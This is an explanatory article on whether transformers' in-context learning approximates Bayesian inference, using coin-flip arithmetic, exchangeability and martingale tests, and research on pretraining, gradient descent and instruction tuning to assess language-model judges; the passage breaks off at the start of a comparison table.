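# Is in-context learning in transformers approximately Bayesian, and does it matter for model-based judges?

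## What would it mean for in-context learning to be Bayesian?

In-context learning occurs when examples in a language model's prompt change its predictions without changing its weights. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which each prediction can draw on any earlier part of the text. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns text into probabilities, until the network predicts well on a very large body of writing. The weights usually stay fixed after that, but if a prompt pairs "Happy New Year" with "Bonne année" and then offers "Thank you", the model will probably continue in French. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) that uses this example, traces the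 term to a 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues. In the standard form of in-context learning, the prompt contains some demonstrations, which are worked examples with labels, and then a query whose label the model must supply.

Researchers disagree about how in-context learning works. Some liken it to gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used in ordinary training, and others trace it to circuits in the network that copy earlier patterns. The Bayesian account is that training gives the model a prior, a set of probabilities over the tasks it might be facing, and that the demonstrations update those probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. This account leaves open how closely the updates must follow the rule, and people who call in-context learning Bayesian do not all mean the same thing by it.

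### A judge with examples in its prompt

The question has a practical side because many developers now use language models as judges, prompting them to score, accept or reject outputs or cases. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) studies a typical judge. One model answers questions about short videos in free text, and a second model, the judge, compares each answer with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it. The judge never sees the video. Its prompt can contain demonstrations, each with a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a Yes or No verdict.

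For example, a small prompt of that kind might start with an instruction for the judge to accept an answer if it matches the reference in meaning. Four demonstrations follow, three ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The prompt ends with a new item. Its question is what the boy is holding, the reference answer is "a kite", the generated answer is "a toy on a string", and the verdict is blank. The model assigns probabilities to "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and the more probable one becomes the verdict.

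So a verdict is a next-token prediction, and the four earlier verdicts are part of the text it is based on. If the judge gives Yes a probability of 0.54, some of that may come from the kite and some from the three earlier Yeses.

### Bayes' rule on four coin flips

If we ignore the questions and answers and keep only the verdicts, three Yeses and a No look like four flips of a coin with an unknown bias, three of them heads. A real judge also reads the items, so the coin flips model only part of its problem, but it is the part with easy arithmetic.

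Call the coin's chance of heads θ. Bayes' rule turns a prior over θ into a posterior, the probabilities after the data:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / p(data)

Suppose the prior is flat, or Beta(1,1), so every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of one particular sequence of three heads and one tail is θ³(1−θ). Averaging this over the prior gives p(data) = 1/20. Dividing θ³(1−θ) by 1/20 gives the posterior density 20θ³(1−θ), which is Beta(4,2) and puts most of its weight on coins that favour heads.

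Predicting the next flip takes one more step. The posterior predictive distribution averages the forecasts of all the possible coins, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(next | data) = ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The predicted probability of heads is 4/6, or about 0.67. A learner that used the observed frequency instead of averaging would predict 3/4, and after a single head it would give tails a probability of zero.

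A prior of Beta(a, b) works like a record of a heads and b tails from before the experiment, so the chance of heads after h heads in n flips is (a + h)/(a + b + n). A learner with good reason to think the coin is close to fair might start with Beta(10,10), and the same four flips would then give 13/24, about 0.54. Both learners have followed Bayes' rule, and they differ because they started with different priors. After 300 heads in 400 flips, their estimates would be nearly equal, at 0.749 and 0.738. But few-shot prompts hold only a handful of demonstrations, so the prior still matters a good deal.

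### Order, and data that the learner makes up

Because we can't inspect a language model's prior directly, we have to judge whether it is a Bayesian learner from patterns in its predictions. Two properties of those predictions provide most of the evidence.

Data are exchangeable when their joint probability does not depend on their order. In symbols, for any reshuffling σ of the positions,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n))

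The flat-prior learner passes this test. It gives the sequence heads, heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, and the sequence tails, heads, heads, heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5. Both products equal 1/20, although the factors differ.

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, follow the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti in treating exchangeability as a judgement about information rather than a physical fact about the data. Someone who calls the flips exchangeable holds that their order gives no information. This is usually right for the judge's four demonstrations, since the developer could have listed them in any order. It would be wrong for a prompt in which later examples correct earlier ones.

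The martingale property is the requirement that a learner's prediction stay the same on average after it conditions on data it has generated itself. Write Pₙ(A) for the probability that the learner gives, after n observations, to the next one falling in a set A. Then

E[Pₙ₊₁(A) | x₁, …, xₙ] = Pₙ(A)

where the average runs over the learner's own forecasts of the next observation. After three heads and a tail, the flat-prior learner puts heads at 2/3. Let it invent a fifth flip. Two times in three it invents a head and moves to 5/7, and otherwise it invents a tail and moves to 4/7. The average is 2/3 again.

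This property is desirable because an invented flip contains no evidence about the coin. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which bases its tests of language models on the property, gives a medical example. A company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial. It uses a language model to generate the other 50, then decides from the completed table whether to continue. If the generated patients shift the forecast on average, the decision rests partly on evidence the model made up.

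Exchangeability implies the martingale property but, as Fortini and Petrone explain, the reverse does not hold. Consider a learner that starts with a 0.5 probability of heads and moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward each new flip. If the flips are sampled from its own forecasts, the forecast stays the same on average, so the learner passes the martingale test. But it is not exchangeable, because recent flips count for more. After three heads and one tail, its forecast is 0.57 if the tail came last and 0.60 if the tail came first.

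A learner can also fail in the opposite way, with predictions that ignore the order of past flips but joint probabilities that are not exchangeable. Suppose it starts from the flat prior but counts every head twice. Shuffling the flips in its prompt changes nothing, because only the totals matter. After three heads and a tail, it gives heads a probability of 7/9, or about 0.778. If it then samples a flip from its own prediction and updates on it, that probability rises to 0.792 on average. It also makes heads-then-tails less likely (1/8) than tails-then-heads (1/6), so its joint probabilities depend on order. Testing a judge only by shuffling its demonstrations would miss this kind of fault.

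### What de Finetti's theorem provides

The link from order to Bayes is a theorem of de Finetti's. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, then there is a prior π over some hidden parameter θ such that

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) ⋯ p(xₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

for every n. For coin flips, θ is the long-run frequency of heads. Anyone who predicts the sequence correctly therefore predicts as if nature had picked a θ from π and flipped that coin over and over, and their forecast for the next flip is exactly a posterior predictive distribution.

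A set of rules for predicting the next observation from the previous ones fixes the probability of every whole sequence, by multiplication, just as the four factors above gave 1/20. If these probabilities are exchangeable, meaning that they don't depend on the order of the observations, then a unique prior exists, even if nobody has written one down or found one inside the learner. Fortini and Petrone describe prediction-first modelling as a form of "Bayesian learning without the prior". A language model is a set of rules of this type, which is why the theorem comes up so often in discussions of in-context learning.

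De Finetti's theorem requires two conditions. First, the sequence must be infinite, or at least extendable without end. If you draw two balls without replacement from an urn holding one black and one white, both orders are equally likely, but no mixture of coins produces draws that always differ. Second, the model's own probabilities must be exchangeable, regardless of whether the data in the prompt are. A transformer reading four coin flips may give weight to which came last, even if the flips themselves are exchangeable. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls transformers that meet this second condition "in-context exchangeable" and applies the theorem only to them.

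### Three claims that share a name

The strongest claim is that the model is exactly Bayesian, meaning that its predictions follow from one prior and one likelihood for every prompt and every order of examples. The likelihood gives the probability of the data under each possible task. Any rule for assigning probabilities to sequences is trivially Bayesian under a prior that puts all its weight on that rule, so the claim has content only once the likelihood is fixed. The usual choice is to treat the demonstrations as independent draws from one unknown task, and Falck and colleagues note that influential papers often make this assumption without stating it. Other choices are legitimate. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) also consider sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, and the predictions of a perfect Bayesian who expects such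 data should depend on order.

When the data are independent draws, a model that clearly violates exchangeability or the martingale property is not doing exact Bayesian inference. Passing tests of these properties supports the claim that it is, but doesn't prove it, because no one can test every prompt. Nothing in a real network's design enforces either property, so it will deviate slightly from both. Falck and colleagues therefore look for violations larger than a good approximation would produce.

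*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) argues that exactness is the wrong standard, and distinguishes it from the weaker property of being Bayes-competitive. A model is Bayes-competitive if it predicts nearly as well, in log loss, as a stated Bayesian reference, whether or not the order of the examples affects its predictions. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. In base 2 it is measured in bits, so the loss is one bit if the model gave the outcome a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave one quarter. KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. If the data follow the Bayesian reference, the model's expected extra loss over a run of predictions is the sum of its expected KL divergences at each step.

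On this view, order sensitivity makes predictions worse, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose the reference probability of Yes is 0.50 for the kite, while the judge gives 0.46 under one order of the demonstrations and 0.54 under the other. Either answer adds about 0.005 bits of expected loss. Averaging the two recovers 0.50 and removes that added loss. Chlon and colleagues prove more generally that the expected loss from using a single order equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative term due to the ordering alone. They add that averaging makes sense only where order is not part of the task, a condition that matters for judges.

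Evidence for competitiveness would be a small KL divergence from a reference chosen beforehand, smaller than the divergence from a sensible rival such as the plug-in frequency. The comparison has to use few examples. After 300 heads in 400 flips, the flat-prior Bayesian and the plug-in rule give probabilities of heads that differ by about 0.001, so a model close to one is close to both. Large gaps that persist as examples accumulate would count against the claim, as would a better fit to the rival. A low average divergence can also hide systematic errors in particular contexts, so *Learning Source Structure* (2026) changes the source that generates the data and checks several consequences of the posterior predictive rule, instead of relying on one match in average loss.

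Neither claim is about the network's internal workings. Many people who say that a model "infers the task" also mean that it holds a posterior internally and updates it as examples arrive. Good predictions alone cannot establish this, because different posteriors can yield the same prediction. A learner with the posterior Beta(4,2) over a coin's probability of heads predicts heads on the next flip with probability 2/3, and so does a learner that is certain the coin's probability of heads is 2/3.

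The two learners' predictions diverge over longer sequences. After one more head, the first learner's prediction rises to 5/7, while the second's stays at 2/3. Aswadi and colleagues use this difference by having the model extend the prompt with a long run of its own flips, recording the share of heads in the completed sequence, and repeating many times. The recorded shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the first learner and would cluster tightly around 2/3 for the second. A histogram of these shares approximates the posterior implied by the model's behaviour, provided that the model's probabilities are exchangeable or become so over long sequences. Otherwise, there may be no single posterior to recover.

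Even then, the model may not represent the implied posterior internally. The other line of evidence comes from the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to a prediction. A researcher can train a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to read off a quantity such as the count of heads. But as Chlon and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows only that the information is available. Testing whether the model uses the count requires changing the activations that encode it and checking whether the prediction moves as it should.

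Part of the difficulty is conceptual, and better experiments will not remove it. With a flat prior, the predicted probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A network that computes this from the two counts makes perfect Bayesian predictions without representing a curve over θ anywhere. Whether it "holds a posterior" depends on whether the counts are enough to qualify, given that they determine the whole curve once the prior is known. Most statisticians would probably accept that they are enough for coins, but nobody has such a simple summary to look for in the case of a judge's idea of what makes an answer acceptable.

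### Which claim a judge's user needs

For someone relying on the judge in the kite example, which claim is enough depends on the purpose. If the judge were exactly Bayesian, with independent demonstrations, their order could not affect the verdict, so one ordering would be enough. It would also be possible to separate two sources of the judge's uncertainty. A Yes probability near one half might mean that the demonstrations leave the standard of acceptance unclear, in which case more of them would help, or that "a toy on a string" is a borderline answer under any standard, in which case they would not. Falck and colleagues show that the martingale property is what allows this split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty.

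A competitive judge can still give inconsistent verdicts, because log loss scores probabilities while the user receives a Yes or a No. The judge that moves between 0.46 and 0.54 loses only 0.005 bits per verdict, but it rejects the answer under one order and accepts it under the other. A developer averaging thousands of verdicts may be able to tolerate such flips if they fall evenly in both directions, but a person with a single case cannot. The claim about an internal posterior matters mostly to someone who hopes to inspect or adjust the judge's starting assumptions directly, and a user who only needs dependable verdicts could do without it.

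None of the three would make the judge correct. The two coin-flippers both applied Bayes' rule correctly, but if each had accepted anything above 0.6, they would have reached opposite verdicts on the same four flips.

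## Why would training on next-token prediction produce Bayesian behaviour?

Pretraining gives a reason to expect Bayesian behaviour from a transformer, even though nothing in its design applies Bayes' rule. This first stage of training adjusts the weights to lower the log loss on each next token, and for certain kinds of text, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is Bayesian. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the argument in a general form.

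### The log-loss argument

Suppose that every training sequence arises in two steps. Nature draws a hidden task θ from a prior P(θ), and then draws a sequence x from P(x | θ). The network sees x but never θ. If it gives each whole sequence a probability q(x), its expected log loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log q(x)]

The network's own term, −log q(x), does not contain θ, so we can add up over the tasks first. Write P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ) for the overall probability of a sequence. The loss becomes

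−Σ_x P(x) log q(x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q)

H(P) is the entropy of the training text, a loss that no predictor can avoid. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals P, so the best predictor gives every sequence its probability under the mixture of all the tasks, each weighted by its prior.

A mixture sounds like a fixed average, but its predictions adapt. Dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of its beginning gives the prediction for the next token:

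P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

This is the posterior predictive distribution. Coin flips show how a network could arrive at it without having Bayes' rule built in. Suppose a training set contains sequences of flips from many coins, with each coin's bias drawn from the flat prior. About two thirds of the sequences that begin with three heads and a tail continue with a head, because coins that favour heads produce that beginning more often. A network that matches this frequency gives the same answer as a Bayesian with a flat prior. Ortega and colleagues describe such data as filtered by Bayes' rule, because among sequences that share a beginning, each task already appears in proportion to its posterior probability.

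The prior in this argument is the share of training sequences that each task produces. If the true task θ* has prior P(θ*), the mixture probability P(x) is at least P(θ*) P(x | θ*), so a perfect predictor's total log loss over a prompt is at most log(1/P(θ*)) higher than that of a predictor given the task from the start. For a task that produces one training sequence in a thousand, that is about 10 bits. A judge that always gave Yes and No equal probabilities would have a log loss of only one bit per verdict, so the bound is uninformative for four demonstrations and starts to be informative after ten or so.

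### Networks with a chosen prior

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the argument into a practical method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. They train transformers, which they call prior-data fitted networks, entirely on artificial data. At each step, a program samples a dataset from a prior the researchers chose and hides some of the labels. The network predicts the hidden labels from the remaining examples, and training adjusts its weights to lower the log loss. They prove that this loss equals the expected KL divergence between the true posterior predictive distribution and the network's prediction, plus a constant. So if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, perfect training will find such a setting.

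One of their tests used Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves with a known formula for the exact predictions. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the researchers also made the settings uncertain, there was no such formula. The network came closer to the right predictions than two standard approximations did, and ran more than 200 times faster.

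These networks have two advantages over a language model. Their designers know the prior and can draw unlimited samples from it. The networks also don't receive the position information that transformers normally do, so the order of the examples cannot affect a prediction. Ignoring order does not guarantee exact Bayesian inference, however, since the learner that counts every head twice also ignores it.

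### A model of documents

Most text is not a list of labelled examples, so the log-loss argument doesn't explain why a model trained on ordinary text should learn from demonstrations. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) address this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* with a simplified model of documents. Each document has a single latent concept throughout, and a hidden Markov model generates its tokens. A hidden Markov model moves step by step among unseen states and emits a token at each one, and the concept determines how likely each move is. In short biographies, for example, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict a document's later tokens well, a language model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones.

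A prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was" poses a similar problem, but it is unusual text. After "German", a biography might continue with "physicist" but hardly ever with "Mahatma Gandhi". Prompts therefore come from a different distribution than the training documents, and the standard theorems about posteriors converging to the truth do not apply. Xie and colleagues had to prove that the unnatural transitions between examples do not outweigh the evidence within them.

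Their proof compares each rival concept θ with the prompt's true concept θ*. After n examples, the posterior odds of the rival are its prior odds multiplied by exp(n·rₙ(θ)), where rₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ settles at a negative number, those odds shrink exponentially. The paper calls the true concept distinguishable if, for every rival,

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

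The left side adds up how strongly each token of an example favours the true concept. The right side is an upper bound on the error caused by the unusual start of each example and by the delimiter (the line break or other mark between examples).

Suppose an example supplies 3 nats of evidence against a rival (nats are the unit for natural logarithms), and the joins between examples can offset at most 2 of them. On average, each example counts against the rival by at least 1 nat, so ten examples cut its odds by a factor of about 22,000. If the joins could offset 4 nats, the theorem would give no guarantee.

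When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples grows without limit. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It covers only the top answer, not its probability, and guarantees nothing for a prompt with four examples. It also assumes that the model fits the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept was among the training concepts. If some rival concepts are too similar to rule out, the remaining excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of an example. Longer inputs can help because they contain evidence about the concept even before the label.

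Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents generated from five concepts, with about 10 million tokens. They trained small transformers on it, as well as LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, when the transitions in the training text were random, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. We would expect the last failure from a learner that chooses among tasks it already knows.

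Other results fit the log-loss argument less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples per prompt, the networks scored as follows:

| Network | Log loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM predicted documents slightly worse than the two larger transformers but got many more prompts right. A low average loss on documents therefore did not determine how well a network handled prompts, which are a different and much rarer kind of text. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did better on prompts because its design resembles a hidden Markov model.

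The order of the examples also affected accuracy, which varied by 10–40% when the researchers gave a four-layer transformer the same four examples in all 24 orders. Some of this variation may be legitimate. In a hidden Markov model, the state at the end of one example affects the start of the next, so even the exact posterior predictive distribution can depend on order. The researchers measured accuracy, not distance from that distribution, so we can't tell how much of the variation was error.

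### Bayesian model averaging

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, keep the hidden concept but not the hidden Markov model. They prove that a perfectly pretrained model performs Bayesian model averaging, which means it weights each concept's prediction by that concept's posterior probability and adds up the results. The proposition holds for any type of network. It follows almost directly from the law of total probability once perfect pretraining is assumed, so the result depends heavily on that assumption.

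Their analysis of imperfect models is more informative. It divides the pretraining error into approximation error and generalisation error. The approximation error depends on how close any transformer of a given size can come to the true distribution, and under certain smoothness conditions it falls quickly as the network gets deeper. The generalisation error comes from training on a finite amount of text, and falls as that amount grows. The bound on performance in a prompt multiplies the total pretraining error by a factor κ, which must be at least the ratio of any prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in pretraining. A developer may send a judge thousands of prompts that each list four video questions with reference answers and verdicts. If such prompts are a million times more common there than in the pretraining text, κ is at least a million, and the bound has little practical value.

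Zhang and colleagues also show how a transformer might carry out the averaging. An attention layer compares the current position with earlier ones and weights their information by how well they match. For a linear task with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the exact Bayesian prediction has almost the same form, but with a different normalisation. Standard attention approaches that prediction, up to a constant factor, as the number of examples goes to infinity. This shows that the architecture can approximate the computation, but not that training leads it to do so.

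### The gradient-descent account

The main rival account is based on what attention layers can compute. Each step of gradient descent changes a model's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attention layer can reproduce the effect of one such step on a small linear model without changing the transformer's own weights.

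Take N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a linear model that predicts w·x. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, gives

w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x is

w·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

The layer computes this by comparing the new input with each earlier one and adding up the earlier labels, weighted by similarity. The match is exact for linear attention, a simplified version that omits the normalisation used in standard transformers.

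Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of this kind on random linear problems without noise. Apart from a difference of scale, the trained weights matched the hand-constructed ones, and the layer made the same errors as gradient descent on inputs outside the training range. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. The researchers proposed that language models learn in context in a similar way, but acknowledged that their evidence came from small transformers and simple regression problems.

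In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared transformers' predictions with those of several textbook methods, including ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error, and ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. The closest match depended on the number of layers. One-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

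### Why ridge regression is also Bayesian

These results may seem to leave little room for Bayes, but ridge regression is itself a Bayesian method under a particular prior. Suppose that yᵢ = w·xᵢ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and that the prior draws each component of w from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²)

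Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2σ² shows that the most probable w is the one that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) ‖w‖²

This is exactly the quantity that ridge regression minimises, with a penalty of λ = σ²/τ². Setting its gradient to zero gives

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs. The exponent of the posterior is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian, and the peak of a Gaussian is also its mean. The ridge estimate is therefore the posterior mean, and ŵ·x is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. Noisier data call for a larger penalty, and as the noise vanishes the answer becomes that of least squares. When Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the prior variance, the ridge penalty that best fitted their transformers was always the Bayesian one.

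A small example shows how the accounts can agree on a prediction but differ on the mechanism. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, σ² and τ² are both 1, and the examples (x, y) are (1, 2) and (2, 3). The sum of xy is 8 and the sum of x² is 5, so the posterior mean is 8/(5+1), or about 1.33. One gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1/3 gives (1/6) × 8, which is the same number. With a third example, (3, 5), the posterior mean becomes 23/15, about 1.53, but the same gradient rule gives 23/9, about 2.56. Tests that vary the inputs can therefore rule out a particular algorithm, but not gradient descent in general. Enough well-chosen steps on the ridge objective will converge to the posterior mean, so a network might well use gradient descent to compute a Bayesian answer.

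Agreement on the mean also doesn't test whether the transformer's uncertainty is Bayesian. After the first two examples, the posterior for w has a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 1/6, so a full Bayesian prediction would be less certain for large inputs than for small ones. Both teams trained their transformers on squared error, which rewards only the right mean, whereas log loss would also reward the right spread.

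In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubt that the gradient-descent results carry over to language models. Those experiments trained transformers directly on regression problems, while a language model learns from ordinary text. The weights that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand also differ from real ones. At the scale of LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in some of the hand-built matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples also ignores their order, but LLaMa-7B's predictions in a news classification task changed when Shen and colleagues reordered eight demonstrations. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

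However, the evidence from example order does not favour the Bayesian account, because exact Bayesian inference from independent examples ignores order too. Gradient descent is also not the only candidate mechanism. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Fu and colleagues on regression, in which transformers improved at the same rate as Newton's method, an algorithm that also uses the curvature of the error and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

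### Where the log-loss argument is weak

The argument describes a predictor with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training. Real transformers can come close when the set of tasks is small. *Universal priors* (2026), for instance, reports a near match to the exact Bayesian estimator for priors with two, five or ten components. But *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the approximation got worse as the number of components and the input dimension grew. The range of tasks in ordinary text is much larger than in either experiment.

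Pretraining also penalises errors on rare prompts only weakly. If one token in a million appears in a context that resembles a judge's prompt, an extra bit of loss on each such token raises the average loss by a millionth of a bit. A model may still do well on such prompts by generalising from more common text, but this does not follow from the log-loss argument.

I think the assumption of a hidden task is the weakest of all.

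The argument alone shows only that the best predictor matches the source of its text. Someone using a model as a judge would also want the examples to be independent given the task. Natural text fits this description only loosely, because articles change subject and later sentences respond to earlier ones. Suppose that people who write answer keys avoid long runs of the same answer. After three Yes answers in a row, a perfect predictor of answer keys would lower the probability of a fourth, while the flat-prior coin learner would raise it. Both would be correct about their own data, but only the coin learner treats the earlier verdicts as evidence about a standard of acceptance.

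### Training on human feedback

Most judges are not purely pretrained models. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences and then scores the language model's responses. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The best solution for a prompt x and response y is

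π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

where r is the reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. For a judge's verdict, it is simpler to use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p):

new log-odds of Yes = old log-odds of Yes + β [r(x, Yes) − r(x, No)]

Suppose the pretrained model gives Yes a probability of 0.54 for the kite, and the reward for No is 0.5 higher than for Yes. The probability of Yes falls to 0.30 when β is 2 and below 0.01 when β is 10. Even if the original 0.54 was a perfect posterior predictive probability, the two lower probabilities come from optimizing a different objective.

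How much this disturbs learning from examples depends on the reward. If the reward gap is the same for every prompt, demonstrations still move the log-odds as far as before, but the model behaves as if it had a stronger initial preference for No. Changing the verdict may take many more demonstrations. If the gap varies with the prompt, demonstrations can also move the log-odds by a different amount.

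Dierking and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of pressure by training three models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. As training went on, the models became less able to give the other side's answer, even when explicitly prompted to. In most of these failures, they also could not identify which answer expressed the requested view. The prompts contained instructions rather than demonstrations, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about learning from examples.

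*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on tasks where the examples in the prompt supply information the model could not already have, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. For Gemma and Qwen, it increased log loss in all 50 comparisons. On ordinary tests of ability, where examples mainly elicit abilities the model already has, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create priors too strong for a few examples to override, but they did not test this explanation.

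They tested a remedy that follows the log-loss argument closely. They trained the pretrained models further on a large collection of such tasks, with the examples in random order and log loss applied only to the answers. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training set, the resulting models had a lower log loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy changed less. It was about the same in ten comparisons, better in three and worse in two.

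## Do small transformers compute the right posterior when it is known?

Nobody knows the prior behind ordinary text, so nobody can work out what a perfect Bayesian trained on it would predict. To check the log-loss argument, researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on artificial data drawn from a prior they choose, as Müller and colleagues did. They can then compute the correct posterior predictive distribution for a prompt and measure how far the network's prediction is from it.

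Small transformers usually get very close to the correct answer when every training sequence comes from a newly drawn task. If the sequences all come from a fixed list of tasks, the networks predict as if they had a different prior from the one in their training data, but only if the list is long enough.

### Mixtures of regression problems

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless linear regression problems with ten-dimensional inputs. The first weight was 3 in half the problems and −3 in the other half, and the other nine weights came from a standard Gaussian. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs from one problem but did not give the sign of its first weight, and the network had to predict the output for a new input.

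An exact Bayesian finds the answer that each family would give and weights it by the family's posterior probability:

prediction = P(+3 | prompt) ŷ₊ + P(−3 | prompt) ŷ₋

Suppose that in the first example the first input is 1, the squares of the other nine inputs add up to 9, and the output is 3. Under the +3 family, the output has mean 3 and variance 9. Under the −3 family, it has mean −3 and the same variance. The observed output is therefore e² (about 7.4) times as likely under the +3 family, which gets a posterior probability of 0.88. The posterior mean of the first weight is 3 × 0.88 − 3 × 0.12, or about 2.3. No problem in the training set has that weight, but using it minimises the expected squared error, the loss the researchers used to train the network.

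The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian mixture at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also asked the transformer for predictions on 20 test inputs after the same prompt, then solved for the regression weights implied by those predictions. These weights were almost identical to the Bayesian ones. A network that first chose one family and then solved the regression would have used a first weight of 3 in the example above, so the results are evidence against that two-step account.

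A further experiment shows that a network's preferences among hypotheses can come from its training data. Panwar and colleagues trained networks on sums of waves of up to ten frequencies. When every training function could use all ten, the network showed no preference for low frequencies, even after only two examples. When the training set mixed ten families, with maximum frequencies from one to ten, the network favoured low frequencies until it had seen enough examples to identify the right maximum. The prior implies this preference, because the lowest frequency occurs in all ten families and the highest in only one. Training on data weighted towards high frequencies reversed the preference.

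The order of the examples didn't affect the networks' accuracy in ordinary linear regression, as exact Bayesian inference requires. But because the researchers trained the networks on squared error, these experiments don't show whether the networks had the right uncertainty.

### Tests of the whole distribution

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares networks' full predicted distributions with the exact ones. One task uses a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The prompt gives some of the pairs and then a new input, whose output the network must predict. The correct prediction gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. After 16 pairs, for example, each of the four remaining outputs has probability 1/4, so the prediction has an entropy of 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings,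 so a network can't succeed by memorising them.

A transformer with 2.67 million parameters reproduced the correct entropy with an average error of 0.003 bits. Two distributions can have the same entropy but assign different probabilities to the same outcomes, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence, which was 0.0008 nats for new inputs.

Another task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence has its own transition and emission probabilities, which appear at the start of the prompt. To predict the next symbol, the network has to update the probability of each hidden state after every observation. The average entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the training length, but rose to 0.013 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50. Because the prompt includes these probabilities, the task tests inference about a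 changing state and provides little evidence about learning an unknown task from examples.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four kinds of network, adding a task in which the network must look up one of many stored pairs:

| Network | Matching task (error in bits) | Hidden Markov task (error in bits) | Looking up pairs (accuracy) |
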